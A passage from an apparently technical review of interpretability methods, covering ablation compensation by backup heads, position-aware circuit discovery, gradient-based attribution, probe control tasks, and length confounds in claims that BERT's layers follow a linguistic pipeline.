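| Main name movers | 0.14 | 1.16 |
| Backup name movers | 0.74 | 0.60 |

Ordinary patching makes the backups look about five times as important as the heads they back up.

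Vaidyanathan and colleagues then built a search method that scores whole sets of heads, starting with large sets and shrinking them. They tested it on GPT-2 Small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama 3.1 8B with five tasks. One of their three measures subtracts the average damage to other tasks from the damage to the target task. With default settings, the method averaged 0.48 on this measure, against 0.47 for patching heads one at a time, so interactions between heads made little difference overall. Holding all eligible later heads fixed lowered every score in GPT-2 and Llama. In Qwen3 it improved the measure that penalises damage to other tasks but worsened the other two. These tests let the remaining heads respond freely, which puts rankings made with fixed heads at a disadvantage.

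The same measure revealed a different error in one of the faster methods they tested, which estimates effects from gradients. In Qwen3, removing the heads this method ranked highest damaged the target task about as much as removing those chosen by the best methods on four of the five tasks. On three tasks, however, it damaged other tasks more than the target, because those heads were giving general support.

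An ablation can also hold only the later heads' attention weights fixed. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) records every head's attention weights in an intact run and reuses them during the ablation. The results were similar to those from ordinary zeroing, which suggests that shifts in attention did little to offset the damage in those experiments.

### Do backups switch on, or were they already active?

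*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that some later components oppose an earlier one all the time. On this account, compensation is the end of that opposition when the earlier component is removed, rather than a reaction to damage.

They place every ablation on a single scale, which they call the dose. Take two texts that differ only in content, and let m be the midpoint between a component's outputs on them and Δ the second output minus the first. Replacing the first output with a value v is a dose of

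λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

A dose of 1 leaves the output unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the texts, and −1 gives the first text the second one's output. For the invented head at position A, the outputs might be 11 and 9, so m is 10 and Δ is −2. Replacing the first text's output with the position-specific mean is then a dose of 0, replacing it with the overall mean is a dose of −4, and replacing it with zero is a dose of −10. Zeroing therefore moves the output ten times as far from the midpoint as the second text's content would. If later layers respond to a low output as a sign of that content, zeroing gives them an exaggerated version of it.

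Ahmad and colleagues varied the strength of an intervention on one or two key neurons in each of four models judging whether statements were true or false. Of the 81 later components they tested, 68 changed their contribution roughly in a straight line with the strength of the intervention, and 52 of those opposed the key neurons. A backup that switches on should instead do nothing new until the signal has fallen to some level, and then increase its contribution. In GPT-2 Small's name-copying circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed a straight line, and all seven were of the opposing kind.

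The straight lines are evidence against a sudden switch, but Ahmad and colleagues note that other smooth curves could fit too. Their main experiments covered one task and one answer position. The lines hold only for doses between 1 and −1, because the response levels off beyond that range. Zero ablation often falls outside it, so the law can't predict how much compensation zeroing a component will produce.

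## Does adding up effects across positions hide or invent a component's role?

An ablation usually removes a head at every token at once and summarises the effect in a single number. If the head helps at one token and does harm at another, that number shows only the net effect. Most automatic methods for finding circuits have the same problem, because they give each connection between two components one score for the whole input.

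### One score per connection

Suppose a connection's score is the change in the right answer's lead over a wrong one when a researcher patches that connection. Here are three invented connections, with scores at two tokens and three ways of combining them:

| Connection | At the subject | At the last token | Sum | Sum of sizes | Largest size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | −3 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
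| B | +1 | +1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| C | +1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

A method that ranks connections by their summed effects keeps B and drops A, although A has the largest effect at both tokens. Summing absolute effects keeps A, but still ranks B above C because B's small effects accumulate. On a long text, a connection with a tiny effect at every token could outrank one with a decisive effect at a single token.

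The sum correctly estimates the effect of patching the connection at every position. For A that effect is roughly zero, but it would be wrong to conclude from this that A has no role.

Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, measured both distortions in GPT-2 Small on the name-copying task from the previous section. Ranking connections by the summed sizes of their effects, instead of by the sum of the effects themselves, changed 17.1% of the top 1% of connections. Rankings made the same way on different subsets of the data differed by only 3.9%. Ranking by the largest size instead of the summed sizes changed 17.5%, compared with 3.6% between subsets. About five sixths of the strongest connections therefore stayed the same in each comparison, so the problem is real but moderate on this task. The second comparison also doesn't show which ranking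 is better, since many small effects can add up to an important one.

### Estimating effects from gradients

Patching every connection separately is slow. GPT-2 Small has on the order of 10,000 connections, according to *Beyond Patching* (2026), and each needs its own run of the model. Edge attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. For each pair of prompts it needs only two forward runs and one backward pass, as *MINAR* (2026) explains:

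1. Run the model on the original prompt and on a counterfactual one, such as the same sentence with other names, and save every component's output.
2. Use the backward pass to compute gradients, which show how much the right answer's lead would change after a tiny change in each component's input.
3. For a connection from component u to component v, multiply the change in u's output by the gradient at v's input.

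In symbols, if z is u's output on the original prompt, z* its output on the counterfactual and M the right answer's lead, the score is

(z* − z) · ∇ᵥM

If u's output falls from 5 to 2 and the gradient is 0.4, the estimated effect is −1.2. The negative sign means patching would reduce the lead, so the connection was increasing it.

The gradient estimate assumes that the effect grows linearly with the size of the change, which is often wrong. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) reports that head 4.11 in GPT-2 Small ranked 7th by real patching but 27th by the gradient estimate, which understated its effect by a factor of 4.4. Separating the scores by position does not correct this error.

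### Separating the positions

Connections within one token are easy to separate by position, because the method can keep each token's score instead of adding them up. Attention is harder to separate because it moves information between tokens. Haklay and colleagues treat a head at each token as a separate unit. That unit depends on earlier tokens through their keys and values, and on its own token through the query. They replace one key, value or query with its counterfactual version, recompute the head's output exactly, and use the gradient only to approximate the rest of the model.

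For example, suppose a head at "barked" puts 0.9 of its attention on "dog", and the counterfactual sentence has "cat" instead. Replacing the value vector for "dog" with the one for "cat" changes the head's output by 0.9 times the difference between the two vectors. Replacing the key can change the attention weights.

This makes the search much larger. On the name-copying task, GPT-2 Small has about 593,000 connections per prompt on average, and Llama 3 8B has about 25.7 million. To build a circuit, the method starts from the model's output at the last token and repeatedly adds the highest-scoring connection that leads into the circuit so far. It then removes any part with no path back to the input.

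### Aligning sentences of different lengths

Averaging scores at token 2 across examples makes sense only if token 2 has the same role in all of them. Position-specific mean ablation has the same requirement. Some earlier automatic methods could also track positions, but Haklay and colleagues note that researchers had tested them only in narrow or highly templated settings.

Their solution is a schema, an ordered list of labelled spans that together cover every prompt. In "The war lasted from 1453 to 14", the schema might label "war" as the subject. In a sentence about the Black Plague, it would give both words of "Black Plague" that label. The score between two spans is the sum of the scores for every pair of tokens, one from each span, averaged over the examples. Opposite effects can still cancel within a span, which is a reason to keep important spans short.

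Haklay and colleagues had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write the schemas. It saw three groups of five prompts, proposed a schema for each group and merged the three into one. It then used the merged schema to label those 15 prompts, and started again if fewer than 80% of the labellings were valid. A valid labelling put every token in exactly one span and kept the spans in the right order. Finally, it labelled the whole dataset one prompt at a time. In one version, it also received a mask marking the tokens that most affected the answer of the model under study, as measured by gradients.

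In a task about years, the mask led Claude to separate the first two digits of the starting year from the last two, as the human-written schema did. Without the mask, Claude put all four digits in one span.

The labelling was not fully reliable. Haklay and colleagues ran the process three times for each method and used the run with the most valid labels. In the chosen runs, 92% to 100% of prompts were valid, and a human annotator agreed with 82% to 100% of the span labels. In the worst single run, 48% of prompts were valid.

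### Smaller circuits with the same answers

Haklay and colleagues used 500 prompts to find each circuit and another 500 to test it, on three tasks:

| Task | Example | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a name | "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" | GPT-2 Small, Llama 3 8B |
| Choosing a later year | "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" | GPT-2 Small |
| Gender bias | "The doctor offered apples to the nurse because she had too many of them", then an unfinished sentence that the model must complete by naming who "she" is | Llama 3 8B |

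They measured faithfulness by ablating everything outside a circuit. Their main measure was the share of prompts on which the circuit's top answer matched the full model's. On all three tasks, position-aware circuits were highly faithful at much smaller sizes than position-blind ones. On the year task, they matched the faithfulness of position-blind circuits with orders of magnitude fewer connections. Schemas that Claude wrote with the mask did about as well as human-written ones.

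A circuit that distinguishes positions is smaller partly because of how connections are counted. A position-blind circuit includes each of its connections at every token, so a connection that matters at only one token of a 12-token year prompt counts 12 times. The smaller circuit is still a more precise description, because the model gives the same answers without the other 11 copies.

The gender-bias results show that a circuit's size can change its answer. Haklay and colleagues used only prompts on which Llama wrongly chose the stereotyped profession ("nurse" in the example). Some small circuits often gave the right answer, but adding more connections brought back the biased one. A researcher who stopped at a small circuit could have mistaken it for the mechanism behind the bias.

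### The place where one reads the answer

Position-aware scores separate the places where components act, but Haklay and colleagues still read the answer at only one place, the end of the prompt. Wang (2026), in *When More Becomes Less*, shows that this choice can change a result. Each prompt began with up to 30 copies of a word, and Wang measured the probability of that same word at one of two places:

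- right after the copies, as in "river river river"
- in a new sentence, as in "river river river. The word I keep thinking about is"

Right after the copies, the word's probability rose with the number of copies and levelled off at about 20, though Wang tested this in only three models. In the new sentence, which all 13 models received, the probability usually rose and then fell, and its average peaked before 30 copies in 12 of the models. In Qwen2.5-14B, it averaged 0.223 after three copies and 0.065 after 30.

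Wang's main statistic makes the fall look more universal than this. For each word, it takes the highest probability at any number of copies, subtracts the probability with 30 copies, and divides the result by the highest probability. The average was above zero in all 13 models, and in all 42 combinations of model, language and sentence in a multilingual test. But the highest probability can't be lower than the probability with 30 copies, so the statistic can't be negative, and random variation alone would push its average above zero. SmolLM2-1.7B scored 0.138 even though its average probability was still rising at 30 copies.

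Comparing three copies with 30 avoids this problem. Of the four models compared this way, two gave the word a clearly higher probability after three copies than after 30, one showed no clear difference, and one gave it a lower probability after three. The reversal therefore occurs in some models, but its size and turning point vary.

Prompt length does not seem to explain the fall. In a smaller test, Wang stated the word once and then added growing blocks of unrelated words, which did not produce the same rise and fall. Explicit requests for the repeated word, such as "The word repeated above is", still produced it.

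Attention would have predicted these results poorly. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the last layer's attention from the new sentence to the copies grew from 0.11 at three copies to 0.47 at 30, while the word's probability fell by about half from its peak at five copies.

Wang changed prompts without removing any components, so any conclusion about ablation is an inference. If a head copies the repeated word, removing it could lower that word's probability right after the copies but have a different effect, or none, one sentence later. A score from one place would not describe the head's role at the other, so researchers should measure the output at several places before naming a head's function. Wang also moved the readout by adding a new sentence, so the two places differed in the kind of continuation they called for as well as in position. Keeping the final sentence the same and inserting neutral text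 before it would separate these two causes.

### A circuit that fits one template

Separating positions also risks producing a circuit that describes a template rather than a mechanism. If every test sentence has the form of "The dog barked", a schema will label token 2 as the subject. A head that always attends to token 2 will then enter the circuit as a connection from the subject to the verb, as would a head that attends to the subject wherever it appears. The scores for keys don't distinguish the two heads. Replacing the key of "dog" with that of "cat" changes little for either, because "cat" is also both the subject and token 2.

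A schema can help separate these heads if the sentences vary in length. Suppose half of them begin with "Yesterday", which the schema marks as an optional span, and a head scores −2 when it reads the subject. The head that follows subjects scores −2 on both halves. The head that attends to token 2 scores −2 on the short sentences and 0 on those with "Yesterday", where it reads "the". Its average of −1 may still be enough to include it in the circuit, so researchers should report scores separately for each kind of sentence.

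Changes of order are harder to handle, because a schema requires every prompt to have the same spans in the same order. Haklay and colleagues had to find separate circuits for prompts with the correct name first and prompts with it second, and their main results use only the first kind. The main gender-bias prompts always put the stereotyped profession second. Llama showed the bias in both orders, choosing the stereotyped profession 64.8% of the time when it came second and 69.5% when it came first. But a circuit found on one order could still include heads that retrieve whichever profession comes second.

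Different circuits for different positions would not prove that the model uses different mechanisms either. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models, using words of different frequencies. The circuits looked specialised for common or rare words. But connections found only with one frequency range also helped with the others, and in the four larger models the connections found with most ranges were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. In small models trained to use different components for two rules, the same tests detected the difference. The researchers did not test circuits for different positions, but their method of running each circuit on every condition would suit that question.

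For the subject example, a researcher would find a circuit on "The dog barked" and run it on "Yesterday the dog barked", "The dog suddenly barked" and reworded sentences with the subject elsewhere. She would move the circuit's connections to the subject's new position without searching for new ones. She should also keep only the selected connections, because Bayat Makou and colleagues found that keeping every outgoing connection of the selected components could raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, which could hide a failure on the new sentences. If the full model still names the right subject and the circuit no longer does, the circuit was specific to the original template.

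## Can a probe mistake position or distance for a layer's speciality?

Probe results, like circuits, can depend on one sentence template. In the "The dog barked" example, a probe identified the subject from the output of a head that attended only to token 2. Researchers also use probes to compare whole layers, and often conclude that a layer specialises in grammar or meaning because a probe reads that information best there. This comparison can mislead if the test examples for grammar and meaning differ in the position of the relevant words or the distance between them.

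### Random labels

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed control tasks to check whether a probe has learned the task by itself. They give every word in the vocabulary a random label, so "dog" might be labelled a preposition wherever it occurs. Grammar doesn't help predict these labels, so a probe can succeed only by identifying each word and memorising its label. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

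They tested ELMo, a language model that predates BERT and is not a transformer, on labelling words by class (noun, verb and so on):

| Probe | Real word classes | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| With one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are equally accurate on the real task, but the more flexible one can memorise nearly as well as it can label, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo.

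Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one seems to specialise in word classes. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to identify from the first layer, which would help a probe predict their classes.

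Control tasks also have limits. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that prompts the model reached 74.48% on random labels, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real ones. The paper questions the assumption that such a score reflects the probe alone. A word's vector usually identifies the word, so part of the score may reflect the model.

A larger gap here is that random labels don't test for position. Each word keeps the same random label wherever it appears, so a probe that reads only position does badly on the control task and therefore looks selective. Suppose such a probe has to label each word in sentences like "The dog barked" as determiner, subject or verb. It scores 100% using position alone. With random labels, it still labels "the" correctly, because "the" always comes first, but it gets only about a third of the other words right. Its accuracy falls to about 56%,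 which gives a selectivity of 44 points. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property, but in this example the vectors might encode only position.

### Position-only probes

A researcher can measure how much position could explain by training a second classifier on each word's position number alone. It would score 100% on the sentences above, so a perfect score from the original probe would not be evidence that the probe uses anything but position. Suppose instead that half the sentences begin with "Yesterday" and the probe only has to classify each word as the subject or not. The position-only classifier then gets five words out of seven right, which is no better than labelling every word "not the subject", and a probe that scores higher must be using something besides position.

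*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes a related control for position within a model's written reasoning. Its probes predict whether patching with an activation from a given point in the reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with activations from earlier points. The control shuffles the true labels among activations from the same position. This keeps each position's success rate but randomises which activations are labelled successes, so a probe trained on the shuffled labels can learn little beyond those rates. All 50 real probes in the main analysis beat this control. They scored higher by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

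The same shuffle would reveal the problem with "The dog barked". Every word at token 2 is a subject, so shuffling the labels there changes nothing, and the real probe does no better than the control.

Researchers can also train a probe to predict position. S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026), in *Through the Bottleneck*, did this in a model of 114 million parameters with a type of attention introduced by DeepSeek. A small shared vector supplies the values and most of each key, while rotary position information bypasses this vector. At layer 12, their probe sorted tokens into 16 position ranges with 21.7% accuracy from the shared vector and 37.2% from the residual stream. Chance is 6.25%, so the shared vector retains some position information, although they call 21.7% near chance and conclude that the vector keeps content and discards position. A probe for a property correlated with position could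 pick up this remaining information.

### Removing the information

A probe that passes these tests still doesn't show that the model uses what the probe reads. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, addressed this by deleting the information and measuring the damage. Their method works on the vectors in BERT's last layer:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict a property, such as word class, from the vectors.
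2. Remove the directions that the classifier relies on.
3. Repeat until a new classifier does at most one point better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Let BERT predict words from the altered vectors.

They added two checks. The first removed the same number of random directions, to measure how much harm comes from losing any information at all. The second gave BERT the correct labels back and retrained what follows, to test whether losing that one property can account for the damage. With its vectors intact, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly, which is high because the words were visible in the input.

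| Property removed | Probe accuracy beforehand | Directions removed | Words predicted afterwards | With random directions removed instead | With labels given back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% | 73.8% |
| Word class, fine | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% | 92.7% |
| Word class, coarse | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% | 97.3% |
| Named-entity type | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% | 96.1% |
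| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% | 97.0% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% | 96.9% |

The probe could easily read phrase boundaries from the last layer, yet removing them did no harm. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process them in earlier layers. Whatever the reason, a researcher who concluded from the probe that the last layer finds phrases would have been wrong about what the model uses there. Across the six properties, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with the damage from removal, although six cases are too few to rule out a relationship.

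The result for word classes is convincing, because random removal did far less damage. The result for grammatical relations is unconvincing, because removing 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT-base vectors leaves very little, and random removal was nearly as destructive. When Elazar and colleagues repeated the test with the words masked, as in most of BERT's training, both kinds of removal left accuracy at 4.67%, because the procedure had erased everything in the vectors. They conclude that BERT needs grammatical relations to predict words, but this experiment can't show whether accuracy fell for that reason or because the vectors were destroyed.

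Removing a property also removes whatever correlates with it. Elazar and colleagues give the example of word position, which correlates with grammatical function. If the subject is always token 2, deleting "subject" also deletes "second token". Giving the labels back doesn't help here, because they would restore both. The test can show that a model uses some information that the probe reads, but distinguishing grammar from position requires data in which the two vary separately.

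### Does BERT process grammar before meaning?

*BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) makes the best-known claim about specialised layers. It reports that BERT's layers follow roughly the same order as older language software, which first labelled word classes, then parsed the grammar, and then worked out aspects of meaning such as who did what to whom.

They used eight labelling tasks. Some label a single word or phrase, for example with its class or the type of entity it names, while others label a pair, such as a pronoun and the phrase it refers to. The probe receives only the vectors for the word, phrase or pair being labelled, so it can use information from the rest of the sentence only if those vectors already contain it.

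For each task, they trained a series of probes. The first sees only the word embeddings (layer 0), the second also sees layer 1, and so on up to the last layer, L. The gain from layer ℓ is the improvement when the probe can see that layer too:

Δ(ℓ) = Score(ℓ) − Score(ℓ − 1)

The expected layer is the average layer number, weighted by these gains:

E = [1·Δ(1) + 2·Δ(2) + … + L·Δ(L)] / [Δ(1) + Δ(2) + … + Δ(L)]

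Suppose a model has three layers, and a probe scores 60 on the embeddings alone, then 70, 85 and 90 as it gets access to each successive layer. The gains are 10, 15 and 5, so the expected layer is (10 + 30 + 15) / 30, or about 1.8. This is roughly the layer at which a typical example becomes solvable, ignoring examples that the embeddings already solve or that no layer solves. Tenney and colleagues note that the expected layer isn't a true expectation, because their score, F1, is not an average over examples.

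Leaving out examples that need no context can matter a great deal. In one analysis of individual sentences, 89% of word classes were already correct at layer 0. The expected layer for word classes therefore describes only the minority of words whose class depends on context.

In BERT-large, which has 24 layers, word classes came first, followed by phrase types, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference. A second measure, based on the weight a probe with access to all layers learned to give each one, produced the same order. Named entities were harder to place because many became solvable at layer 1, but the learned weights were slightly higher for the upper layers.

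Tenney and colleagues present the order as an average and give examples that break it. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first label "toronto" as a place and switch to an organisation only after labelling it as the thing that got "smoked". Most of the gains came in the first seven layers, and they attribute this to shortcuts that solve many easy cases from shallow statistics.

Distance could be one reason some cases are easier. A word class belongs to one word, whereas a pronoun may be many words away from the phrase it refers to. If BERT needs more layers to connect distant words, coreference would appear in later layers even if no layer specialised in meaning.

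### The same tasks at equal lengths

Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend tested this explanation in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First* (2021). They confirmed the earlier experimental findings but disputed the interpretation. For each example, they measured context length, the distance from the first to the last word that the label concerns. This is 2 for the entity "New York City" and 7 for the link between "the dog" and "itself" in "The dog that chased the cat hurt itself".

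The experiments used BERT-base, which has 12 layers, and seven of the eight tasks, leaving out word classes. The expected layer for coreference, semantic roles, dependencies and relations between nouns rose as longer examples were included. The tasks have different mixes of short and long examples, so differences between their expected layers may partly reflect example length.

An invented case shows how a difference in mix can reverse an order. Suppose the expected layers of two tasks are as follows:

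| | Short examples | Long examples | Share of long examples | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 3 | 6 | 90% | 5.7 |
| Task B | 4 | 7 | 10% | 4.3 |

Task A's average is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.7, and task B's is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 7 = 4.3. In an example of Simpson's paradox, A seems to need later layers than B on average, although it needs earlier ones for both short and long examples.

Slobodkin and colleagues found that real tasks could produce such a reversal. Dependencies had a lower expected layer than named entities in all four length ranges. But in a deliberately extreme mix that differed from the original data, with every dependency spanning nine or more words and every entity three to five, dependencies would have the higher expected layer.

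To compare tasks fairly, they calculated the natural direct effect, a quantity from the statistics of cause and effect. It is the difference between two tasks when both have the same mix of lengths. If E(A, c) is task A's expected layer for examples of length c, and P(c | A) is the share of A's examples with that length, then

NDE(A→B) = Σ꜀ [E(B, c) − E(A, c)] × P(c | A)

The formula takes the gap between the tasks at each length and averages these gaps, weighted by A's mix of lengths. In the invented example, the gap is 1 at both lengths, so the result is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1. Task B needs one more layer than A, whereas the raw averages put B 1.4 layers lower than A.

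The result can depend on which task's mix of lengths is used. If B's expected layer for long examples were 5 instead of 7, B would be one layer higher than A on short examples and one layer lower on long ones. The effect would be −0.8 with A's mix and +0.8 with B's, so neither task would come first in general. It therefore helps to report each length separately, which Slobodkin and colleagues also recommend when comparing several tasks.

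Among the real tasks, matching the lengths made the gap between one pair more than 50 times larger and shrank another by 86%. The first ratio is so large because the gap changed by 1.24 layers and must have started at only about 0.025 of a layer. The second gap fell by 0.73 of a layer, from about 0.85 to 0.12. Changes of around one layer are still substantial in a 12-layer model, and in some cases they reversed the order of two tasks.

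Slobodkin and colleagues could obtain 196 rankings of the seven tasks by choosing a separate mix of lengths for each task. Seven tasks can be ranked in 5,040 ways, so about 96% of the possible rankings could not be obtained this way. Many of the 196 require very different mixes across tasks, so they exaggerate the problem that the matched comparison solves. The result shows how easily the choice of test data can change the order, but not that BERT's layers have no order.

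The size of the length effect is uncertain, partly because the researchers trained each probe on examples of all lengths and separated the lengths only at test time. If long examples were rare in training, a probe might need more layers for them because it had learned them poorly.

The other difference is in how the examples are averaged. A task's ordinary expected layer gives more weight to examples on which the layers improve the score more. If half the examples are long, and BERT's layers add 40 points on those but only 10 on the short ones, the long examples carry 80% of the weight. The formula for the natural direct effect would give them 50%. Some of the change after matching could therefore come from this difference in weighting.

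### Is distance part of what makes a task semantic?

Defenders of the original order could reply that matching lengths removes a real difference between tasks. Understanding a text often requires connecting distant words, and a pronoun far from the phrase it refers to is a normal case of coreference. Slobodkin and colleagues themselves call context length a mediator, meaning that the task influences the typical length, which in turn influences the layer, so the effect through length is still an effect of the task.

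Matching examples by distance can also change the kind of example being compared. In "The dog hurt itself", grammar alone determines what "itself" refers to. In a longer passage that mentions several animals, the reader may need to use the meaning to work out which one "it" refers to. If coreference and dependencies are compared only over short distances, an unusually large share of the coreference examples may be ones that grammar alone can resolve.

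The reply works for a claim about where BERT resolves ordinary coreference, because ordinary cases include long distances, but not for the claim that later layers specialise in meaning. That claim requires later layers to matter more for meaning than for grammar when distance is the same. If they only connect distant words, they should matter just as much for long grammatical links. The original comparison can't show which is true, and the distance-matched comparison supports different answers for different pairs of tasks.

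A method without task-specific probes gives some support for an order among layers. Li (2022), in *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models*, fitted a statistical model to the vectors at each layer and measured how unusual the vectors of a faulty sentence were. In three language models, errors of grammar stood out at earlier layers than errors of meaning. In RoBERTa, violations of common sense did not stand out at any layer. Distance could still matter if readers can detect an error of meaning only from a word further away, so a decisive test would match the distance between the faulty word and the word it conflicts with across both kinds of error.

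### Syntax probes in larger language models

A cleaner way to test distance is to lengthen a syntactic link without changing its type. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) did this in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* by inserting adverbs between subjects and verbs, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves". They studied layer 16 of Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and BERT-large.

Their main tool, the structural probe, is designed to recover a sentence's whole grammatical tree. It learns a linear transformation of the word vectors that makes the squared distance between two transformed vectors match the number of grammatical links between the words. In "The dog barked", "the" is one link from "dog" and two from "barked". The researchers then connect all the words by the set of links with the smallest total distance and count how many true links this recovers. They also tested a variant,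 the polar probe, which learns the direction and type of each link as well.

Both probes were biased towards nearby words. A distance of three words between subject and verb lowered accuracy by about 40 percentage points, although the polar probe's accuracy fell more slowly with distance. In ordinary web text, accuracy also fell as the linked words got further apart, but how predictable the words were made little difference.

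The polar probe also made errors when a noun came between the subject and the verb. In sentences such as "The mouse by the cat moves", it tended to link "moves" to "cat" as well as "mouse", and produced more wrong analyses than right ones. The problem was somewhat milder in BERT. Diego-Simón and colleagues connect this with BERT's ability to attend in both directions, which the other two models lack.

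Distance can't explain all of this. The polar probe made more errors when the nearby noun matched the subject in number ("The mouse by the cat moves") than when it didn't ("The mouse by the cats moves"). The word positions are the same in both sentences, so the probe must have been responding to some property of the words. It also wasn't simply picking the nearest noun, because extra adverbs would not have affected that choice.

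The researchers also separated distance from grammatical depth. In "The cat believes that the fox expects that the mouse moves", each subject is next to its verb, but later pairs are deeper in the tree. Accuracy generally fell with depth, although it recovered somewhat for the deepest pairs. In "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves", the deepest pair, "fox protects", is also the closest. Here accuracy improved with depth, so closeness more than offset the effect of depth.

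A baseline replaced the probe's distance between two words with the number of places separating them, plus a little random noise. If the noise is small, the resulting tree links each word to its neighbour. This is the whole-tree equivalent of the fixed-distance rule for attention heads. The probes did far better than this baseline and also better than the untransformed vectors. They therefore recover real grammatical information, though much less reliably over longer distances.

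The weakness may lie in the probes rather than the models. Diego-Simón and colleagues point out that most links in the training data join adjacent words, which biases a probe towards short links. The models might also encode distant links in a form that a linear probe can't recover, or fail to encode them accurately. Training probes on sentences with more long links would help to distinguish these explanations.

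The skew towards short links could also affect which layer researchers consider best for grammar. Diego-Simón and colleagues chose layer 16 because earlier work had found that it encoded dependencies best. Suppose a probe gave these accuracies at two layers of a model:

| | Adjacent words | Distant words | Overall, if 90% of links are adjacent | Overall, if 50% are adjacent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
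| Earlier layer | 95% | 50% | 90.5% | 72.5% |
| Later layer | 90% | 70% | 88.0% | 80.0% |

The earlier layer would seem to specialise in grammar on the first set of sentences, and the later layer would on the second. The task, probe and model are the same in both cases, and only the distances between the words differ.

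## Do models solve some meaning-based tasks by position?

Uneven distances between words in the test sentences can make a layer look specialised, but a model can also use position to solve the task. To answer "What does Tim love?", it might work out that Tim came fourth in a list of people and then retrieve the fourth food. A component that carried "fourth" would help answer every such question, and its effect would remain with better test data, but it would be wrong to label it the component for people's tastes.

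To tell the two apart, one needs an intervention that makes place and identity lead to different answers.

### Avoiding a name or avoiding a place

In the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 Small's name mover heads attend to "Mary" because four earlier heads steer them away from "John". Wang and colleagues call these S-inhibition heads, where S is the repeated name, the subject of the last clause. The S-inhibition heads attend from the end of the prompt to the second "John" and change the name movers' queries.

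The S-inhibition heads could be passing on "avoid John" or "avoid the second of the two names". Both lead to "Mary", so ablating the heads can't show which it is. Wang and colleagues therefore ran the model on altered sentences, saved the four heads' outputs and patched them into the run on the original sentence. The table illustrates each alteration and gives the average lead of the right name ("Mary") over the wrong one ("John"), measured on the scores that the model turns into probabilities:

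| Names in the altered sentence | Repeated name | Its first place | Lead of "Mary" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … John | John | Second | 3.55 |
| Anna and Peter … Peter | Unrelated | Second | 2.45 |
| John and Mary … Mary | Mary | Second | 1.77 |
| John and Mary … John | John | First | −0.99 |
| Peter and Anna … Peter | Unrelated | First | −1.96 |
| Mary and John … Mary | Mary | First | −3.16 |

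The model followed position rather than name whenever the two conflicted. Patched outputs from "John and Mary … Mary" carried the right position but the wrong name to avoid, and the model still favoured "Mary". It switched to "John" when the outputs came from "John and Mary … John" and carried the right name but the wrong position.

Wang and colleagues summarise the six results as

lead ≈ 2.31p + 0.99t

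Here p is 1 for the original position and −1 for the other position, and t is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the other name. The position signal thus has more than twice the weight of the token signal. The formula's average error is about 0.28, and adding a constant of 0.28 reduces it to about 0.10. Something outside these four heads may therefore slightly favour the right name.

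The position signal comes from earlier heads that attend from the second "John" to the first one or to the word after it. Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with those from sentences in which the repeated name was in the other position. This reduced the lead by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. When the replacement outputs came from sentences with different names in the same positions, the reduction was less than 8% as large. The earlier heads therefore find the repetition by matching content but pass on its position, the reverse of what a previous-token head does.

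"Place" doesn't seem to mean the token's number in the text, because patching from sentences with a longer opening left the lead almost unchanged, at 3.57 against 3.56. Wang and colleagues expected it to be mostly the distance between the two mentions of the name. But all 15 of their templates join the names with "and", and in any one template the first name is always two tokens further from the repetition than the second. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, broke the outputs of attention layers into simpler features and found that the signal depends instead on whether the repeated name stood before or after "and". They recovered 93% of the lead with prompts that differed in other respects. If they are right, joining the names differently, as in "Mary, together with John", should weaken the signal.

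The S-inhibition heads have a real function in this task. When the names were replaced at random but their positions were kept, the heads' outputs preserved 69% of the lead, which is the kind of result a positional head should produce. "Inhibition" describes their effect well, but "subject" is a poor label for the information they carry, which is mostly the position where a repeated name first appeared.

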